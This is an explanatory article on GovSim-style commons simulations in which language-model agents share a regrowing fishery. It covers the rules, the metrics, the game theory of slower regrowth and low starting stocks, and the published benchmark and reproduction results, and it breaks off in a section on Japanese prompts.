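# Scarcity and regeneration sweeps in commons simulations with language-model agents

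## How does a commons simulation with language-model agents work?

A commons simulation is a computer experiment in which several agents draw on one shared resource that grows back over time, such as the fish in a lake. In each round, every agent decides how much to take. If the group takes more than the resource can replace, less is left for the next round, and if it keeps doing so, the resource collapses and the run ends. Since 2024, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, as the agents. The models receive the rules in ordinary English, output the amount to take as a number, and exchange messages between harvests.

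Much of this research uses GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), an open-source program that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated its main experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, and a separate team did so in *Reproducibility Study* with small open models such as Phi-4. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses GovSim's fishery, 12-month limit and metrics, with groups of three as well as five. Some experiments take GovSim's standard rules as a baseline and change how fast the resource regrows or how much of it there is, to find where groups begin to fail.

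### Common-pool resources

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource that many people can draw on and that each user's harvest diminishes for the rest. Fishing grounds, groundwater, forests and irrigation systems are the usual examples. A commons resembles a public good such as street lighting in that keeping people out is costly, but differs in that use depletes it. Economists distinguish the stock, such as the fish in a lake, from the flow of units that users take out of it. The stock has to survive if there is to be any harvest next year.

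The conflict arises because a fisherman who lands an extra ton keeps all the money from it, while everyone who fishes there shares the cost of a smaller stock. The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". He argued that each herdsman on a pasture open to all does better by adding one more animal, so they all do so and together ruin the pasture. His remedy was coercion that the users agree to impose on themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom responded with field evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She documented communities that had kept a commons going for centuries under rules they wrote and policed themselves, including Swiss villages with alpine meadows and Spanish farmers with irrigation canals. Ruin is therefore not inevitable, and the outcome depends a good deal on whether the users can talk, watch each other and enforce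 what they agree.

GovSim's agents can do the first two of these. They talk every month and learn what everyone caught, but the standard rules include no fines and no way to exclude anyone. All five agents have the same role and the same right to harvest, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out. That paper introduces a variant in which one agent may seize the whole remaining pool. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds enforcement in another variant, where agents write rules and vote on them, and the program carries them out.

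### One month in GovSim

The five agents in the fishery are named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. In a standard run, all five use the same language model. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, which is the most it can hold (its carrying capacity).

**Harvest.** Each agent privately names a catch between 0 tons and whatever the lake holds. The program collects all five numbers before it removes any fish, so that nobody gains by going first. If the requests don't exceed the stock, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise, the program hands out the fish ton by ton, each ton to a random agent whose request is still unfilled, until the lake is empty. If the lake holds 100 tons and all five agents ask for 100, each gets about 20. The lottery does not shrink large requests in proportion, so an agent can get more that month by asking for more. If four agents ask for 10 tons and the fifth asks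 for 100, the four will almost always get their 10 and the fifth will get the remaining 60.

**Publication.** The agents then gather for a group chat. A scripted moderator (the mayor, in the fishery) opens it by reading out what each agent caught. Experimenters can switch this announcement off to see whether agents lie about their catch. In the sample prompts, the mayor reads out catches but not requests, so the other agents can't tell an agent that asked for 100 tons and received 20 from one that asked for 20.

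**Discussion.** The agents can say anything. Each time an agent speaks, it also states whether the conversation is finished and, if not, who should speak next. Curvo and colleagues list a default limit of ten conversation steps. In one exchange that Piatti and colleagues print, GPT-4 agents had caught a total of 49 tons and left 51. John worried that they were "cutting it close", and Kate proposed a collective limit of 40. Both were more careful than necessary, since 51 tons double to more than the lake can hold. The program does not force agents to keep to any agreement at the next harvest.

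**Memory and reflection.** After the chat, each agent writes down, in a full sentence, anything it needs to remember for planning. In a further step called reflection, it rereads its stored memories and draws general conclusions from them. Later prompts include these dated notes and a record of what the agent wanted to catch and what it caught. The underlying model does not change during a run, so the agent carries only this text from one month to the next. Piatti and colleagues adapted the architecture from "generative agents", a 2023 design by Joon Sung Park and colleagues for simulating people in everyday life. They cut down its detailed daily planning and extended its one-to-one conversations to groups.

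At the end of each month, the program doubles the remaining fish, up to 100 tons. Once the stock falls below 5 tons, the resource has collapsed and nobody can catch any more fish. Otherwise the next month begins, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

Agents harvest for the first time before they first talk, so a group that empties the lake in month one does so without any discussion. Curvo and colleagues give this as the main reason their weakest groups lasted only a month or two.

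### What the agent reads

Every decision prompt opens with the same block of rules. In the fishery, the rules give the agent's name and occupation, the carrying capacity, the monthly doubling, and the price of one thousand dollars per ton. They state that each fisherman wants to "optimize his income in the long run over many months", that the catches will become public, and that the fishermen can use the chat to negotiate and persuade. They also include a worked example in which the lake holds 90 tons, the five fishermen catch 30 in total, 60 remain, and reproduction brings the stock to 100. After the rules, the prompt gives the agent's memories and the question of how many tons to catch, with an instruction to think step by step.

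The rules tell the agent how the resource grows, but the agent has to work out the safe catch. The rules don't give the group's limit (50 tons from a full lake), an equal share of it (10 tons), or the collapse level (5 tons). Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid pushing agents towards cooperation or greed. If anything, the worked example leans slightly towards restraint, because it shows a harvest well inside the safe range and no case in which the stock shrinks. The question could push the other way, because it offers the agent a range that runs up to the entire lake.

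The prompt also sensibly omits the 12-month limit. An agent that knew month 12 was the last would have no reason to leave fish behind, and if all five knew it, each would have to consider what the others might do in month 11. With "many months" and no end date, even a purely selfish agent has a reason to preserve the fish stock.

### One growth rule, three stories

Piatti and colleagues wrote three scenarios around the same arithmetic.

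| Scenario | Agents | Shared stock at the start | What one unit of harvest is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | Fishermen | 100 tons of fish in a lake | Catching a ton of fish |
| Pasture | Shepherds | 100 hectares of grass | Grazing one flock, which eats a hectare |
| Pollution | Factory owners | A river that is 100% unpolluted | Making one pallet of widgets, which pollutes 1% of the water |

In all three scenarios, the remaining resource doubles at the end of the month, up to 100. An agent that understood this shared structure would behave identically in each, but the models score better in the fishery than in the other two. Since the mathematics is the same, the gap must come from the wording. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agent only has to think about fish, whereas a shepherd has to convert sheep into grass and a factory owner has to convert widgets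 into dirty water.

Curvo and colleagues added a fourth story, in which housemates have to take out rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. It has the same mathematical structure as the other three, but the resource is something nobody wants.

### How much is too much

The sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest in a round that leaves the next round's stock no smaller than this round's. Write h(t) for the stock at the start of month t and g for the regeneration factor, the number by which the remaining stock multiplies each month. The threshold f(t) is then the largest whole number x that satisfies

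g × (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t).

With g = 2, this is half the stock. From a full lake of 100 tons, the group can take 50, because the remaining 50 double to 100. If the stock has fallen to 60 tons, the group can take 30.

A small overshoot illustrates the conflict. Suppose everyone catches 10 tons from the full lake except Luke, who takes 11. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98. To refill the lake, the group must cut next month's catch to 48 tons, which is 0.4 tons less for each agent if they share the cut equally. Compared with everyone catching 10 tons in both months, Luke gains 0.6 tons, each of the others loses 0.4, and the group loses 1.

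Modest overfishing can also empty the lake. If all five agents ask for 12 tons every month, the group removes 60 tons in the first month and leaves 40, which grow to 80. In the second month it removes 60 again and leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the requests exceed the stock, and the lake is emptied.

### The metrics

Piatti and colleagues score each run on several measures, because a group can do well on one of them and badly on another.

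*Survival time* is the number of months the stock stays above 5 tons, with a maximum of 12. *Survival rate* is the share of runs that reach month 12. Each combination of model and scenario has five runs, so a model's survival rate in one scenario moves in steps of 20 percentage points.

*Total gain* is the amount an agent collects over the whole run. The published tables give the average for the five agents, which has a nominal maximum of 120 tons, or 10 tons a month for 12 months.

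*Efficiency* compares the group's total harvest with 12 times the initial threshold, or 12 × 50 = 600 tons. A group could collect 650 tons by harvesting 50 tons a month for 11 months and then emptying the lake in month 12, but the formula counts any total above 600 as 100%.

*Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) of the agents' total gains. It equals 100% when all five agents collect the same amount. If one agent collects twice as much as each of the other four, equality falls to about 87%.

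*Over-usage* is meant to be the percentage of individual harvest decisions that exceed the sustainable amount.

The table works these out for three imaginary groups, on the assumption that the lottery splits the last fish evenly in the middle case.

| | 10 tons each, every month | 12 tons each, every month | 20 tons each in month one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time | 12 months | 3 months | 1 month |
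| Total gain per agent | 120 | 32 | 20 |
| Efficiency | 100% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| Equality | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Over-usage, each catch against the group's threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-usage, each catch against a fifth of the threshold | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows a combination that is common in the published results: one month, a gain of 20 and an efficiency of 16.7%. The agents took all 100 tons at the first harvest. They averaged 20 tons each out of a possible 120, or 100 tons out of 600 in total, which is 16.7%. If equality is exactly 100%, the catches were identical, which suggests that all five agents asked for 20 tons. If all five had asked for far more, the random lottery would have produced an equality of around 90%.

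In their reproduction, Curvo and colleagues report an average gain of 30 for Llama-2-7B in runs that ended after one month. Five agents dividing 100 tons can average at most 20 tons each, so no division could produce that figure.

### A discrepancy in over-usage

The last two rows of the table differ because Piatti and colleagues use "threshold" in two ways. Their printed formula for over-usage compares each agent's own catch with f(t), the limit for the whole group. If the formula is taken literally, an agent could take 50 tons from a full lake, five times its equal share, without counting as overfishing.

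Their universalization hint, a line they add to an agent's memory in some experiments to prompt the thought "what if everybody did that?", has the same ambiguity. It states that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount, which the main text gives as f(t). At full stock, that would mean everyone taking more than 50 tons each, which doesn't help an agent decide whether 20 is too many. The hints in the appendix are more sensible because they use 10, which is one agent's share. The pollution hint refers to each factory owner making more than 10 widgets, and the pasture hint also contains the figure 10.

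The reported results suggest that the software also measures over-usage against each agent's share. In the reproduction's groups of GPT-4o-mini agents, each agent took exactly 20 tons in the first month, and the over-usage score was 100%. The score would have been zero if the software had used a limit of 50 tons.

For several models whose groups lasted one month, Piatti and colleagues report an over-usage of exactly 35.71%, with no variation between runs. However, five agents making one decision each can only produce multiples of 20%. The reported figure equals 5/14, so plausibly all five agents overfished and the program divided by 14 instead of 5. If so, the original over-usage figures for short runs are much too low, and survival time and gain are safer measures for those runs.

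### Three explanations of collapse

If the lake is empty after one month, that result alone does not show why the agents emptied it. They may be unable to work out how much the resource can yield without shrinking. They may know the safe amount but misjudge what the others will take. Or they may be greedy, taking more than their share for income now even though they understand what it will do to the resource.

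## What changes in the problem when the resource regrows more slowly or starts lower?

Slower regrowth reduces the amount that a group can safely take. It also lowers the reward for leaving anything behind, so a selfish agent has more reason to empty the lake. A group that fails at a lower regeneration factor may have miscalculated how much it could safely take, or it may have responded to the stronger temptation. A low starting stock leaves the selfish calculation much as it was, but the best plan is now to stop fishing for a while.

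### The safe harvest

For a stock of h tons, solving the threshold condition g(h − x) ≥ h for the group's harvest x gives

x ≤ h(1 − 1/g).

The group can sustainably take a fixed fraction of the stock, which is half at g = 2 but only a sixth at g = 1.2. This threshold rises with the stock, so it reaches the maximum sustainable yield when the lake is full. The table gives the figures for a full lake of 100 tons and five agents.

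| Regeneration factor g | Threshold for the group | Equal share per agent | Result if each agent takes 10 tons every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 13.3 | Lake refills every month |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | Lake refills every month |
| 1.5 | 33.3 | 6.7 | Lake is empty in month 3 |
| 1.2 | 16.7 | 3.3 | Lake is empty in month 3 |

The last column matters when interpreting a sweep because an agent that always takes 10 tons would look competent in the standard game (g = 2), where that is the right amount, but would deplete the lake at g = 1.5. Changing g distinguishes an agent that works out the threshold from one that always takes the same amount.

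Rounding also matters more. GovSim counts in whole tons, and at g = 1.5 the equal share is 6.7 tons, which most people would round to 7. Five agents taking 7 tons each exceed the threshold by less than 2 tons a month, but they empty the lake in month eight.

### Logistic growth and the demand-to-yield ratio

In GovSim, fish breed equally fast in a sparse lake and in a crowded one, until the stock hits the carrying capacity. The logistic rule, which Schaefer applied to fisheries in 1954, is more realistic. It sets the growth in each round at

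rS(1 − S/K),

where S is the stock, K the carrying capacity and r the regeneration rate. Growth is slow near zero because there are few fish to breed, and slow near K because the lake is crowded. To find the peak, set the derivative r(1 − 2S/K) to zero, which gives S = K/2. Putting that back into the formula gives a growth of rK/4. The best stock to hold is therefore half of carrying capacity, whatever the value of r, and the maximum sustainable yield is rK/4. Halving r halves the yield.

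*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for an energy reserve that four language-model agents share. Because the agents have electricity needs to meet, scarcity can be defined precisely as a demand-to-yield ratio, which is what the group needs each round divided by the most the reserve can regrow in a round. A need of 11 kilowatt-hours against a peak yield of 13.75 gives a ratio of 0.8, so everyone can have enough indefinitely. If the peak yield is 9.17, the ratio is 1.2, and somebody has to go short or the reserve will shrink.

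GovSim's agents don't need any fish, so a lower g makes them poorer but never forces them to choose between going without fish and depleting the stock. If each of the five agents needed 8 tons a month, the ratio of total need to sustainable harvest would be 0.8 at g = 2 and 1.2 at g = 1.5. A sweep over g in standard GovSim therefore tests restraint under slow growth, but does not yet test scarcity in this stricter sense.

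### Slower growth makes grabbing more attractive

Each ton of fish left in the lake adds g − 1 tons in a month, as long as the lake has room. That is a gain of 100% at g = 2 but only 20% at g = 1.2. As the gain shrinks, catching the fish now looks better than leaving them to grow.

The following comparison between sharing the fish and taking them all at once is calculated from GovSim's rules and is not a published result. Suppose four agents take their equal share every month. The fifth can do the same indefinitely, or it can request all the fish in the first month. Under GovSim's lottery, a single agent that requests everything almost always gets all that the others leave, and nobody catches anything afterward.

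Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff one month later counts compared with a payoff now. From a full lake, an equal share is s = 20(1 − 1/g). Sharing forever is worth s/(1 − δ), and grabbing is worth 100 − 4s. Sharing is at least as good when

δ ≥ 5/(g + 4).

| g | One-off catch of a lone grabber | The same catch in months of sharing | Lowest discount factor at which sharing pays |
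|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46.7 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 73.3 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 1.2 | 86.7 | 26 | 0.96 |

Slower growth raises the discount factor needed to make sharing worthwhile, because each agent's share shrinks and the others leave more fish to grab. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues for another month. At g = 1.2, an agent that expects the game to last fewer than 26 months does better by emptying the lake while the others keep sharing. Sharing for the 12 months of a standard run would give each agent only 40 tons, but if all five try to empty the lake, each gets half that, 20 tons.

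Rivalry between agents raises the discount factor needed to sustain the lake. A sole owner choosing between a steady harvest and emptying the lake needs a discount factor of only 1/g, or 0.5 at g = 2. For n agents, the threshold is n/(g + n − 1), so larger groups need more patience at every growth rate.

The calculation assumes that no agent knows of a last month, that the other four keep to their share, that every ton is worth the same, and that total depletion is the only way to cheat. The last assumption favors cooperation the most. In the earlier example, Luke took one ton too many and the group then shared the repair equally, so he gained 1 ton and lost 0.4 a month later, which leaves him better off at any discount factor. Meeting the threshold is therefore necessary for equal sharing but not sufficient. Below the threshold, even threats can't deter an agent from taking everything, because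 doing so already reduces its own future catch to zero.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they computed benchmarks for their reserve. Under scarcity, self-interested use depletes the stock at a discount factor of 0.90 but not at 0.95.

### Patient agents can still empty the lake

Suppose an agent expects the other four to ask for all 100 tons. If it asks for 10, it gets 10 and the others divide the remaining 90. If it asks for 100, it gets about 20. The lake ends up empty either way, so the agent may as well ask for 100. The same holds for each of the others.

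Everyone grabbing everything is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone. This is true at every value of g and for every degree of patience. Even an agent that cares only about preserving the fish gains nothing by taking less, because a single other agent asking for the full 100 tons is enough to empty the lake. When the discount factor is high enough, sharing can also be an equilibrium, and which one a group reaches depends on what its members expect of one another.

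Slower growth makes that expectation matter more. Take an agent with a discount factor of 0.97, which is above the threshold at all four values of g. Suppose it thinks the others will either all keep sharing or all grab in month one. At g = 2, sharing is the better bet if the agent sees at least a 4% chance that the others will share. At g = 1.2, that chance must be at least about 41%. An agent can thus be patient, correct about the threshold and willing to share, and still empty the lake because it doubts the others. A collapse in month one, before the agents have talked, is equally consistent with greed and this kind of doubt.

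### A known last month

If the end is fixed and known, the sharing equilibrium disappears for selfish agents. In month 12, each agent asks for everything, because fish left in the lake are worthless to it, and each gets a fifth of the stock. In month 11, a ton that an agent leaves behind becomes g tons, of which it will get g/5. At g = 2 that's 0.4 tons, so the agent takes the ton now. Everyone else does the same, so month 11 becomes the effective end, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to month one.

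The argument would fail only if g were above 5, far outside the usual range. Piatti and colleagues avoid this unraveling by leaving the 12-month limit out of the prompt. An agent that still guesses the experiment is short has some of the same incentive, and the incentive is stronger at g = 1.2, where a ton left behind returns only 0.24 tons to it.

### Starting with 20 tons

A low initial stock poses a different problem. Suppose the lake can hold 100 tons but starts with 20, and g = 2. The sustainability threshold is 10 tons, or 2 per agent. If the group harvests exactly at the threshold, the stock stays at 20 tons and never recovers.

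| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Each month from 4 to 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest at the threshold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Rest first | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 480 |

The second group lets the stock double to 40 tons and then to 80. In month three it takes 30 tons, leaving 50, which is enough to refill the lake. Each of its members ends the year with 96 tons, compared with 24 in the first group. Staying within the threshold keeps the stock from shrinking, but when the stock starts low, the threshold is a poor guide to how much a group should catch.

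Letting the resource rest has firm theoretical support. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) studied a fishery in which agents choose how much effort to put into fishing. They proved that a single owner who values future income as highly as present income should fish each round either with maximum effort or not at all. They also trained small neural networks by trial and error to fish there, showing them a repeating signal that had no connection to the fish, much like the day of the week. In one run with two agents and three signal values, the agents learned to take turns fishing on two of the values and to leave the fishery alone on the third.

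A lower starting stock leaves agents less room for error, but sharing doesn't require more patience. With 20 tons in the lake and g = 2, the equal share is 2 tons and a lone grabber can get 12, which is six months of sharing, the same as with a full lake. If each agent takes one ton more than its initial share every month, a full lake runs out in month four and a 20-ton lake in month two.

Under logistic growth, a harvest that is sustainable at a higher stock can deplete a resource that starts low. With K = 100 and r = 0.8, for example, the peak yield is 20 units a round. A group that takes 15 units a round can do so forever if the stock starts at 30, because the resource regrows 16.8. If the stock starts at 20, the resource regrows only 12.8, so the stock falls, growth falls with it, and the resource soon runs out. The threshold is a stock of 25, where regrowth equals the harvest.

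### Efficiency scores across a sweep

GovSim scales efficiency to the initial threshold and caps it at 100%, so a low initial stock distorts the score. With 20 tons at the start, a total harvest of 12 × 10 = 120 tons is enough to score 100%. The group that harvests at the threshold and the group that first lets the stock recover, then collects four times as much, both score 100%. Against the 600 tons that a full lake could supply, they would score 20% and 80%.

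A group can even score 100% efficiency while emptying the lake. This happens if it catches nothing for two months, 30 tons in month three and all 100 tons in month four, for a total of 130 tons, with the lake empty eight months before the run ends.

A sweep over g has a similar problem, because the benchmark for efficiency shrinks along with the threshold. Ignoring rounding to whole tons, a group that empties a full lake in the first month scores 12.5% at g = 3, 16.7% at g = 2, 25% at g = 1.5 and 50% at g = 1.2. A chart of efficiency against g could therefore show improvement where behavior has not changed. Survival time avoids this problem, but it also can't distinguish the group that collected 480 tons from the one that collected 120. Total gain can, if it is compared with the best total available in that setting.

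### When maximum effort is harmless

In some environments, agents cannot destroy the resource even if they all harvest at maximum effort. Danassis and colleagues calculated the threshold at which this becomes true. In their model, agents who all fish at maximum effort remove a fixed fraction of the stock, and that fraction is smaller when the environment can support more fish. Let S be the stock at which an unfished population settles, N the number of agents, E the maximum effort of each, and r a growth parameter such that a very small population multiplies by e^r in one step.

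All agents fishing flat out remove the fraction NE/(2S). A small population survives this if what remains grows back in full, which requires (1 − NE/(2S))e^r > 1. Rearranged, this gives the *limit of sustainable harvesting*:

S = e^r NE / (2(e^r − 1)).

Above this size, the resource survives even if no agent shows restraint. The formula resembles GovSim's threshold, since the largest fraction that agents can remove is again 1 − 1/g, with e^r in place of g. The *limit of immediate depletion* is S = NE/2. At or below this limit, maximum effort removes the entire stock in one step.

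With E = 1 and r = 1, the two limits are 0.79 and 0.5 units of stock per agent. Slower growth raises only the upper limit, which reaches about 2.26 at r = 0.25. This leaves a much wider range in which reckless fishing kills the resource gradually and the agents have time to notice.

Above the upper limit, agents can avoid depleting the stock without restraint, but their catches can be poor because fish become harder to catch as the stock thins out. Below it, the agents have to learn restraint, which was difficult for the trained networks in large groups. Without the common signal, groups of 32 and 64 avoided depletion only where restraint was unnecessary. With the signal, groups of 64 still failed to avoid depletion at 0.8 times the upper limit and below.

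By this standard, every GovSim run takes place below the limit of immediate depletion. Each agent may ask for all the fish in the lake, so five agents that ask for as much as they can will empty it, whatever the regeneration factor or starting stock. This is useful in an experiment because survival always reflects the agents' choices. It also makes GovSim harsher than many real fisheries, where boats and daylight limit the catch.

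### When depletion is rational

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) is an economic model of this kind of game, in which two parties fish the same population. Each party takes the other's behavior into account and bases its catch on the current stock rather than on the other's past actions. In the usual version of the model, carrying capacity is set to 1, and the next period's stock is the stock left after fishing raised to a power α between 0 and 1. A higher α means slower growth. Each party's benefit is the logarithm of its catch.

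The equations have an exact solution. With a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 0.5, a single manager would hold the stock at 45% of carrying capacity, and two rivals would hold it at 29%. With slower growth, at α = 0.9, the single manager would hold it at 15% and the rivals at 3%. Rivalry does far more damage when the resource regrows slowly, but it never drives the stock to zero. This is partly because the assumed logarithmic payoff makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, and the assumed growth rule makes a tiny stock rebound very fast. GovSim has neither property, since each ton earns the same thousand dollars and a small stock grows no faster in proportion than a large one.

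*The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) examines the whole class of such games, again with players who base their decisions only on the current stock. It shows that rational, self-interested users do not always overexploit the resource, and gives an example in which they take too little. In every case, their payoffs are lower than the best they could have achieved together. Whether the stock survives therefore does not prove whether its users cooperated or acted selfishly.

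Destroying the resource can also be rational. Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, derived the exact condition under which exhausting the resource as fast as possible is an equilibrium. The condition holds if there are enough players, if they are impatient enough, or if each can harvest fast enough. It also holds whenever the players' discount rate is at least as high as the resource's maximum growth rate, so slow regrowth alone can bring it about. Sorger showed that this equilibrium can exist alongside others in which the stock survives, as GovSim's arithmetic also allows.

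A risk of sudden collapse gives agents a further reason to harvest quickly. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact*, Walker, Weikard and Richter (2015) added to Levhari and Mirman's model a chance that the stock dies out, which increases as the stock shrinks. When growth was slow and discounting heavy, the best plan was to take everything at once rather than wait for a recovery that might not come. This held even for players who cooperated fully, though free-riding made it optimal under a wider range of conditions. However, when they counted what a defector earns while running the stock down, full cooperation was stable only between two players, and only if discounting was light and growth was slow. How regrowth affects the incentive to defect thus depends on the growth rule, the risk of collapse and what the players do after a defection.

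Players who remember past behavior can do better than players who look only at the stock. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, allowed threats in the fish war by letting a player's catch depend on how the others had behaved. Such threats can leave everyone better off, although repeated or severe defections limit what cooperation can achieve. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* summarizes two decades of similar work, in which credible punishment sustains cooperation under certain conditions. GovSim's agents have the memory and public catch reports that such threats require. Besides talking, however, they can punish a defector in the standard game only by taking more fish themselves, which also hurts the agents who kept to their share.

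## How often do groups collapse under the standard rules?

In the 2024 benchmark, about nine runs in ten collapsed. Newer models do much better in the fishery. When eight models from 2025 and 2026 played a version of it, nearly three-quarters of the runs reached month 12. There is less evidence on the other two scenarios and on the largest current models.

### The 2024 benchmark

Piatti and colleagues say they tested fifteen models in their standard runs, which included discussion, but their detailed tables list sixteen. These are four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic's Claude 3 family, and nine open models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model played each scenario five times. The temperature, which controls how much chance affects each choice of word, was zero, so a model always picked the most likely next word.

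If all sixteen models completed their fifteen runs, 25 of 240 runs reached month 12. Five models account for all 25.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Each of the other eleven | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

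Most groups that failed did so in the first month. In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, all five runs ended after one month. With seven of the models, including Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku, the agents used up the resource in the first month of every run in every scenario, before they had talked to each other.

Some groups survived without making good use of the resource. The GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo groups survived every fishery run, but GPT-4o's agents averaged 71 tons each over the year and GPT-4-turbo's averaged 109, where the maximum was 120. The GPT-4o groups left two-fifths of the sustainable catch in the lake.

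### Same arithmetic, different results

A model's record in the fishery did not reliably predict its record in the other scenarios. GPT-4-turbo's groups survived every fishery run and no pasture run, although both scenarios follow the same growth rule. All five pasture runs lasted two months, with an average gain of 23.1 per agent, so the agents must have grazed more than 80 of the 100 hectares in the first month. The rest grew back to between 31 and 36 hectares, and the group could safely have used about half of that. By then the agents had held their first discussion, but they still grazed nearly all of the available pasture.

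The fishery was the easiest scenario on average, but Claude-3 Opus groups did slightly better in the pasture. All five of the model's pollution runs ended after one month.

Average survival times can also mislead, because some models' runs either lasted the whole year or ended almost immediately. Qwen-110B's groups averaged 3.6 months in the pollution scenario. Only one of the five runs reached month 12, and given that, the published average and spread fit only one set of results: one run of 12 months, two of two months and two of one month.

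### What five runs can support

A full 12-month run cost about $5 with GPT-4o, $20 with Claude-3 Opus and $30 with GPT-4, which helps explain why there were so few runs. Five survivals in five runs is not decisive, because a model that survives half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of producing that result. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true survival rates that fit the data, is 48% to 100%. For no survivals in five runs, it is 0% to 52%.

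Pooling the three scenarios narrows the range of plausible survival rates, but not enough to rank the best models. GPT-4o's 8 survivals in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate from 27% to 79%, and Claude-3 Opus's 7 with a rate from 21% to 73%. GPT-4o ranks first by a single run. Even its lead over Qwen-110B, 8 survivals to 3, could be luck, since a gap that large would appear about one time in eight between two equally good models.

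Other results are more certain. A model with no survivals in 15 runs probably has a true survival rate below 22%, so the eleven weakest models did not fail just by chance. The difference between GPT-4-turbo's results in the fishery and the pasture is also hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.008).

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true at temperature zero. Piatti and colleagues note that some randomness remains in the software that runs the models, but it was sometimes very small. The five fishery runs with Llama-3-8B all had an equality score of exactly 67.60%, which suggests that the agents made the same requests each time. Five such runs provide little more information than one, and none about how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt.

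### Runs without discussion

Piatti and colleagues repeated the experiment without the group chat for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs. The table gives average survival time in months. The original tables label one row "GPT-4", but its figures with discussion are GPT-4-turbo's.

| Model | Fishery, with chat | Fishery, no chat | Pasture, with chat | Pasture, no chat | Pollution, with chat | Pollution, no chat |
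|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Groups lasted about a month longer on average with discussion, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). GPT-4o groups in the pollution scenario and Claude-3 Opus groups in the pasture lasted much longer with discussion, but in five of the twelve comparisons the groups without discussion lasted longer. In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo groups reached month 12 without discussion.

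Piatti and colleagues report a clearer effect on over-usage, which was about 22 percentage points higher without discussion. That comparison may be unsound, because many one-month scores have an unexpected divisor of 14, which seems to come from counting chat messages as well as harvest decisions. Four runs at 5/14 and one at 5/13 would give both the average of 36.26% and the spread published for Llama-3-70B in the pollution scenario. Counting messages would explain a divisor that varies between runs of the same length.

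Silent runs have no messages to count, so a group that overfished at every harvest could score 36% with discussion and 100% without it. Multiplying GPT-4o's fishery score by 14/5 to correct for this raises it from 0.35% to only about 1%, still far below the 32% of its silent groups. But the same correction would raise GPT-4-turbo's pasture score from 35% to 98%, above the 74% without discussion, which would reverse the result.

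### Do the results reproduce?

The two original claims that have received the most scrutiny are that only the largest and most capable models can sustain the resource and that the universalization hint prolongs survival. Curvo and colleagues and *Reproducibility Study* both confirm the second claim.

Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time, so they tested only the fishery, with three runs per model. All eight models from the original study had the same outcome as before. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived, and the other six collapsed within two months. The figures differed slightly, with GPT-4-turbo's agents collecting the full 120 tons each instead of 109 and the two Llama-3 models lasting two months instead of one.

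Of the added models, only DeepSeek-V3 survived. It is a very large open model, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its agents averaged 119 tons each. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B collapsed within two months. At this point the claim about size still looked right, but it was no longer limited to closed commercial models.

Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) reported in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* that larger models again did better in their replication, but models with reasoning-oriented training outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers tested Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The improvement required more computation.

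*Reproducibility Study*, published in 2026, goes further and disputes the claim. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers written by the much larger R1, reached a sustainable equilibrium. Llama-3-70B, which has five times as many parameters, had used up the resource in the first month of every 2024 run. Size did predict survival among the 2024 models, but these later results suggest that it was partly a proxy for training quality.

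### Japanese prompts

Curvo and colleagues also translated the fishery prompts into Japanese. They thought models might cooperate more in Japanese because the text they were trained on could reflect the culture's emphasis on the group. They used DeepL for the translation and had a Japanese speaker check part of it.

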